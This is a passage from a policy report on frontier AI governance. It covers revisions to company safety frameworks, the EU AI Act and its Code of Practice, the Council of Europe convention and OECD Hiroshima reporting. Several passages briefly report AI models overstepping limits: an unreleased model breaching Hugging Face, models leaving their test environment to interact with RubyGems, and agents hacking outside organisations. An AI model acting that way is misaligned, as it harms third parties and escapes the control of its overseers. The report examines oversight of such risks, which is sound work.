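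### How the frameworks changed

The Seoul commitments let companies revise their approach, so a framework that complied in February 2025 could be quite different a year later. Two companies changed their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both new versions were less specific.

xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, it "may" give outside testers or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, and that became "may notify" too. The final version dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds as well. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills.

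Google DeepMind's version 2.0 set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 instead compares progress with unquantified "historical rates". It also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors already offer. Its text replaces the names of three internal councils that oversaw decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company published a justification for these changes, according to Stelling's team. If so, both failed to keep their Seoul promise to explain such changes, one of the few that is easy to keep.

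Some loss of precision may be reasonable, because a company can discover that a threshold measures the wrong thing, and rigid rules can lead people to argue about whether they have crossed a line when they should be thinking about the danger. The Frontier Model Forum also argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when rivals have weaker safeguards. But if each company is allowed to lower its safeguards once another has done so, one careless release can lower the standard for every company.

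OpenAI adopted such an exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's earlier policy barred the release of any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the revised framework, the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the change, and some praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing an updated framework.

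That framework came under pressure in the summer of 2026. A few weeks after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that another model, Astra, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The company also extended its monitoring to cover all training of this kind in which its most capable models use tools. These measures were stronger than most frameworks promise, but OpenAI adopted them voluntarily.

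Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds it had imagined years before. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With suitable tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before, and it announced stronger safeguards for the release. Safeguards may greatly reduce the risk from a model with critical capabilities, and clause IV calls for a judgement of whether they do. OpenAI made that judgement about its own product, under a framework it was replacing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on new rules at the end of September.

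In its first framework, OpenAI gave a Preparedness team the job of testing models, forecasting risks and reporting to an internal advisory group. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders had no obvious way to check whether the team still existed, even though the published framework depended on it.

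### One clause, 2023 and 2026

Anthropic's policy is the clearest example of how a threshold clause can change. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures.

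In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Readers found the new wording unclear, so in April the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

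The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop training stronger models if a model crossed a dangerous threshold before its safeguards were ready. The policy in force since 2026 makes this optional, which is hard to reconcile with clause IV of the Seoul commitments. Anthropic did publish its reasons at length, which companies are asked to do under the Seoul text when they change their approach. Stelling's team contrasts this with the unexplained changes elsewhere.

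Other parts of the policy became stronger. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has been able to request an outside review of those reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The July version (3.4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the reports and the outside reviews. Employees also have more ways to raise possible violations. Outsiders will probably learn more about Anthropic's models under the new policy than under the old one, but they have lost the clearest test of whether the company was keeping its commitments.

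### Whether anyone answered for a broken promise

No institution is responsible for deciding whether a company broke the Seoul commitments. A signatory that missed the February 2025 deadline could expect a poor rating from The Midas Project and perhaps critical press coverage. That pressure was evidently not enough for six companies, which had still not published a framework ten months later.

Some companies do report their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its own policy, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Few companies volunteer this much, and the disclosure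 is evidence that someone inside was checking. But Anthropic found the lapses, judged their seriousness and rewrote the rule itself, and no outsider was in a position to object.

Governments have started to base laws on the frameworks. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling's team note that it is unclear what would legally count as a violation. The two highest-scoring companies responded with separate documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, including the EU's Code of Practice. The voluntary policy remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and the company says this policy includes practices that go beyond the law. A company with two documents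 can relax those extra practices without changing the document that regulators enforce, and it can promise more in the voluntary document than its lawyers would accept in the other.

### The network of safety institutes

The leaders' annex on safety science, which accompanies *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya, the only African member, had not been among the leaders at Seoul. China was not a founding member.

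The members then tried testing the same models together. For the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and whether it made things up when answering questions about a supplied text. The institutes found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result, a serious problem if governments are to rely on each other's findings.

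A second exercise, led by Singapore, covered ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. A country like Kenya could use this finding, and few companies would have had much reason to look for it. In 2025 the members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. They concentrated on how to run such tests reliably, so governments learned more about testing agents than about the dangers of any particular model.

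The first two exercises also avoided the problem of access by using Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma, which are open-weight models that an institute can test without asking for special access. Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's agreement. Four major developers had said at Bletchley that they would allow it, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the British institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British government whether it would push for mandatory commitments, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

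Some institutes gained better access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, signed agreements that allow the American institute to examine their models directly. But each agreement is voluntary and involves only one company and one government. Joining the network does not give Kenya or Australia a right to the same access, or to see what the American testers found.

Several of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name fits the joint exercises, which were mostly about how to measure models, but it is further from the testing plan that governments had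 discussed at Bletchley.

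## 2024 to 2026: legally binding disclosure rules

Two European texts go further than the Seoul commitments, because one is law and the other could become law. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It puts duties directly on developers, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty puts duties on governments, but by late October 2026 too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

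### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius. The convention applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, such as software that helps a city decide who gets housing benefit. It has no separate rules for frontier models.

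Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate such risks, including documenting and monitoring them and, "where appropriate", testing a system before its first use. Article 14 deals with remedies. If the city's software turns a family down, information about the system must be available to authorized bodies. Where appropriate, the family should also learn enough to contest the decision, and it needs an effective way to complain.

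Most of this disclosure happens inside one country. The main exception is Article 25, under which parties exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. But they do this "as appropriate", so a government that learned of a dangerous test result could still withhold it.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) accepts in its explanatory report that these measures can be voluntary, so a government might meet the requirement with a code of conduct. Norway chose to apply the obligations in full, as did the EU, which will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. A committee of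 PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. For frontier AI, the choice of how to cover companies is probably the most important in the treaty, since companies develop nearly all the models.

States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, but these activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. It would presumably apply if a model escaped a test and accessed a hospital's patient records, but not if a model only produced an alarming score in a laboratory.

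Each party must report its actions to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the member governments, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes, but it cannot fine a state or inspect a company. Any real enforcement would come from the independent oversight that parties must set up at home.

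No party owes a report yet, because the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch government's treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl) listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel and Switzerland. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

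The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. The 15 members that have signed, among them Norway, Ukraine and Georgia, could supply the missing three. The convention enters into force at least three months after these requirements are met. If the fifth ratification had arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

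China did not take part in the negotiations. It could join only after the convention enters into force and every existing party agrees to invite it.

### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers. All of these companies must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers have further duties if their models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. This category roughly corresponds to frontier models.

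Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the general documentation requirements, but not once a model reaches this level.

Such a threshold can miss capable models, so the European Commission can also designate models that fall below it. According to its guidance on agents, a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in that choice. A panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, can also alert the Commission to models they consider dangerous.

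### What the developer has to do

The developer's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers usually plan training runs of this size well in advance, so the notice can arrive long before the model is finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

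Article 55 then sets four continuing duties:

1. Test the model with up-to-date methods, which includes having people try to make it misbehave, and document the results.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

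Reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities as appropriate. Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not meet this definition, and some computer break-ins do not either.

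These provisions leave many details open, such as what an adequate risk assessment contains and how many days amount to "undue delay". The Commission addressed these gaps with a code of practice.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their obligations under the AI Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, and other companies have to show this some other way.

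A signatory writes a safety framework, much as the companies promised in Seoul. The framework defines risk levels by what a model can do and states which risks the company would accept. It must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest level reached so far. The company has four weeks after notifying the Commission to confirm the framework, then five business days to give the AI Office access to it. The company must always fully assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people.

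The model report goes well beyond the Seoul text. The company sends it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The company explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It also attaches reports from independent evaluators and, for each relevant test, at least five randomly chosen examples of model inputs and outputs, which help the regulator judge how good the tests were. Companies must normally use outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified.

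The Code also sets deadlines for the first report on a serious incident, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

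A company has longer to report a death than a power cut, probably because a failing grid can harm more people each hour, whereas it can take time to work out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The Act's own definition of a serious incident does not include the five-day category, which seems to cover an agent that breaks into another company's servers, even if nobody is hurt.

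### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller companies. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. The list contained no large Chinese developer.

Companies' decisions on whether to sign the Code did not match their Seoul records. Mistral AI had missed the Seoul deadline for a framework but signed the Code, which requires it to write one, while Meta had published a framework but would not sign. The Act still binds Meta, but the AI Office has to judge its compliance without the Code's deadlines and templates, which may mean more questions for both Meta and the Office.

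### Powers, fines and dates

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, sets out the enforcement powers that began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The corrective measures include restricting a model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

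The EU has since passed an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which delayed other parts of the Act but not these powers.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, after the delay |
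| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, after the delay |

The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company with worldwide turnover above €500 million in the previous financial year, 3% of that turnover. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, so the Commission could fine Google at most about $12 billion in 2026 if it counted the whole group's turnover. An actual fine would probably be far lower, since the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to hand over information or for supplying incomplete or misleading information.

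The EU has few staff to use these powers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36. They can draw on the expert panel, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Even so, a single frontier developer may well have more people testing its own models than the EU has to test the models of all developers.

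### The first enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

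Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report about an earlier incident, in May 2026. OpenAI's models had left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The duty to report applied in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

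The most serious case so far concerns two agents, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, that hacked outside organisations during the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Nobody had the right to make such demands under the Seoul commitments.

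Whether the Act covers the incidents is less certain. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this excludes the incidents. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus and describes the Act as product legislation, which depends on someone placing a product on the market.

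The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory. The Commission's position fits Article 55 better, since it would be strange for a duty to control systemic risk to exclude the months when a company first learns what a model can do. But a court could easily reject that position, and then the strongest disclosure law in the world would not cover some of the incidents that governments most want to hear about.

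The only enforcement steps that the Commission had made public by early December were requests for information. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step that would not be enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

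### Who sees the information

Most of the information that AI developers send to the European Commission is not made public. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Developers publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk. Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

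National authorities in the EU may receive incident reports, but some countries have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for the Act, according to 高.

Governments outside the EU have no right to this information. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators with whom they have a confidentiality agreement. A government without such an agreement can read only the published summaries. It may still benefit indirectly, because a company that fixes a flaw for European customers will often fix it for everyone.

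### State laws in the United States

California and New York have the main American laws of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest rules are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU could fine Google. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. The US Senate voted 99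 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### Whether the rules are a burden

Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Google signed the Code but worried that the rules could slow down AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets has some basis, because a model report describing a company's safeguards and test methods would be very useful to a rival or an attacker, and the AI Office would hold one for every frontier model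 on the European market.

Defenders reply that the rules mostly codify what leading companies had already promised. The Seoul commitments largely support this, since both they and the rules include a safety framework, risk thresholds, protection of the model's parameters and some outside testing. Even xAI, which complained that other parts of the Code would harm innovation, accepted the safety chapter. The compute threshold also exempts almost every small company from the heaviest duties.

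But most companies had not fully kept their Seoul promises. For a company that already writes careful frameworks and tests its models thoroughly, compliance mostly means more paperwork and legal work. A company that made the promise and then did little would have to hire people and might have to delay a release. The complaint and the reply can therefore both be correct about different companies. The incident deadlines and possible fines are new for all of them.

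In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected that a draft of the Code made it "entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Under the final version, companies must consider such risks when they look for dangers, but these are not among the four risks that always need a full assessment. The Code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, as the Seoul commitments did. The AI Office can now ask a company to justify that decision and can order it to do more, but it still has no common European limit to apply.

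## 2025 to 2026: company risk reports to the OECD

Since February 2025, the OECD has published companies' reports on how they manage AI risks, to monitor the G7's Hiroshima code. It publishes these reports in full, whereas the public mostly doesn't see the detailed reports that developers send the European Commission. Companies choose whether to report to the OECD and what to write, and nobody checks their answers.

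### The Hiroshima code

G7 leaders agreed on the code on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, after talks on generative AI that had begun in Hiroshima that May. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, they call on developers to take 11 actions:

1. Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
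2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.
4. Work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among developers, governments, civil society and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Protect models, data and buildings against theft and attack.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
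8. Invest in safety research.
9. Give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Contribute to international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 3 is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Under it, developers should publish a report for every significant new release, detailing their safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Action 4 covers dangerous capabilities, including unintended ones, and attempts to get around safeguards. For example, a company that finds its model can copy itself to other computers, one of the risks the code lists, should share this with public authorities "as appropriate", so the company can decide which authorities to tell and when.

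The G7 also promised to develop tools to help organisations "stay accountable", and in 2024 it gave the OECD this job. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD opened the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

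### How the reporting works

A company can file if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or adheres to the OECD AI Principles. China meets none of these conditions, so Alibaba and DeepSeek could not file from China.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections on risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate, and file again at least every 12 months.

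Nearly all the questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* are about a company's practices. For example, one asks how a company shares information about incidents, but none asks it to list the incidents it has had. A company could therefore answer every question honestly without disclosing a single accident or test score. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe the result as a bird's-eye view of how an institution behaves, which readers cannot easily get from documents about individual models. ("HAIP" stands for the Hiroshima AI Process.)

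OECD staff check that the company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the company under a HAIP brand. It warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

The OECD can ask companies that file for supporting information that it will not publish. It can also remove a company from the list for giving false information, failing to file each year or acting in a way that contradicts its report. Because staff do not check the substance of reports, they would probably learn of a contradiction only if an outsider pointed it out. The yearly deadline also seems flexible. OpenAI and Microsoft filed in April 2025, and their next reports are for the third quarter of 2026, more than 14 months later. The OECD was replacing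 the questionnaire in the meantime, which may explain the delay.

### The first round

The OECD received 25 reports in 2025. Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24, of which nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. The organisations that submitted them included five large American developers, several Japanese telecommunications companies and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD registry shows which of the main Western developers had filed by 30 November 2026.

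| Developer | Filed in 2025 | Filed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in which Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the 20 reports it had received by then. Amazon's report arrived too late to be included. According to an OECD summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, companies generally assessed risk by combining measurements with expert judgement. Those that build highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Large companies tended to consider risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on their own sector.

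Many companies tested their systems by red-teaming, and a growing number used AI tools to test other AI systems. The OECD also found incident response plans, collaboration within the industry and more willingness to share lessons from failures. Some companies published updates about incidents or joined groups that exchange information on threats. However, companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information through contracts, which the public cannot read. Practice on training data was also inconsistent.

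These findings are based on what companies wrote about themselves, so they are decent evidence of which practices a developer now thinks it should claim to have, but much weaker evidence of how well those practices work. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure, and that they emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. If that influence is real, some of the practices in these voluntary reports may exist because of binding law.

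### Two answers to one question

The OECD published the first reports from OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 April 2025. Both companies had to describe how they test whether a model is ready to move beyond development.

According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company gave more than 100 outside testers access to successive versions of GPT-4o over several months before its launch. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI also names the American and British safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo, as partners.

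Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which directs the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers do the same. Readers cannot compare the two companies' testing from these reports alone, and the short answers do not mean that Anthropic tests less.

Another problem with links is that a company can change the linked page. Most answers in Anthropic's 2025 report cite the *Voluntary Commitments* part of the hub. That page now describes a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that Anthropic published eight months after filing the report. Anthropic has archived the earlier text, but the report does not link to the archived version. About a third of the reports that Bogen and colleagues studied relied heavily on links to outside sources.

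The reports are easier to compare when both companies write out an answer. Both were asked how they classify risks. OpenAI explained that a model with a "Critical" capability needs sufficient safeguards before the company can develop it further. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. It names three capabilities that call for extra review: help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberattack skills and advanced autonomy. Both companies describe a point at which they say they would stop, but neither gives a measurable level. OpenAI's answer also leaves out the exception for rivals' releases that it adopted that same month.

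The yes-or-no question about incidents produced the most comparable answers, but possibly the least useful ones. It asks whether an organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all answered yes. So did Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy that explains elsewhere in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it does not develop AI and has no infrastructure for sharing information about incidents.

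Sara Hooker, then vice president of research at Cohere, anticipated the difficulty in February 2025. MLex quoted her as wishing luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile developers' responses, but she saw value in standardising some of the questions.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new questionnaire on 28 May 2026, during a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. The form is simpler, which should make reporting easier, especially for small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). Respondents identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use), and the form indicates which questions suit each role. It also includes new questions about agents.

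The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces much of the original version's written reporting with checkboxes and changes how it handles several of the topics that matter most for frontier models.

| Topic | First version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Describe how you test | Tick the methods you use, then describe who decides on deployment and what evidence they need |
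| Severe risks | Part of a general question on classifying risks | A separate question on how you define the threshold for unreasonable risk |
| Incident reports | Do you use them? (yes or no) | Describe how you use them to update risk assessments and correct problems |
| Secure testing | Describe when and how it takes place | Tick measures such as cutting off internet access, or describe your approach |

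The OECD's threshold question refers to the Seoul commitments, and a box on testing in neglected languages comes from the New Delhi commitments. Developers that use outside testers must state whether a national safety institute was involved.

More organisations took part in 2026. The registry listed 60 reports by 30 November 2026, including 35 from that year. Of those 35, 16 appear to come from organisations that had filed before and 19 from newcomers. Ten came from organisations in France, which held the G7 presidency and had none in the first round. The newcomers include the operator of the Paris metro, an online marketplace for freelancers and a legal research company.

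The number of reports more than doubled, but coverage of frontier developers barely changed because Cohere is the only newcomer that had signed the Seoul commitments. By the end of May, roughly 55 organisations had pledged to use the new form, including Amazon and Mistral AI. Only about 20 had filed by 30 November, and neither Amazon nor Mistral AI was among them.

This growth reduced detail on some questions but not on others. A company that ticks "independent third-party red teaming" no longer has to explain who the testers were or how long they had, so an answer like OpenAI's about GPT-4o is now optional. Companies can tick the same box for three months of expert testing or for an afternoon's. But the new form requires written answers about thresholds, who can approve a release and what kind of incident information a company shares. A developer that answers these fully will reveal more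 about its decisions than the first version required, and even a brief answer will be easier to compare with a competitor's.

Broader participation could also affect the OECD's next analysis, which will cover reports submitted by 1 September 2026. Most of the 31 reports the OECD published on 2 October came from organisations that use AI or build products with it but do not train frontier models. Readers would learn little about dangerous capabilities from averages across such a group. The new role categories should help if the OECD reports results for model developers separately.

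### Incidents, hazards and the press

The OECD has a separate programme for recording what goes wrong with AI systems. Its paper on definitions, one of the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, it is an incident if an agent corrupts a hospital's records and a patient receives the wrong drug, but a hazard if an engineer stops the agent just before it reaches the records.

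The OECD's terms therefore include near misses, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes them. The OECD intends its definitions to work across borders, but each government can decide which incidents and hazards to cover.

In 2025, the OECD then published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 standard criteria for describing an event. They include what happened and when, the type and severity of the harm, who was affected, the economic sector, and details of the model, its data and its task. If Japan and Canada both used these criteria, their officials could combine their records and notice, for example, that the same model had failed in the same way in both countries.

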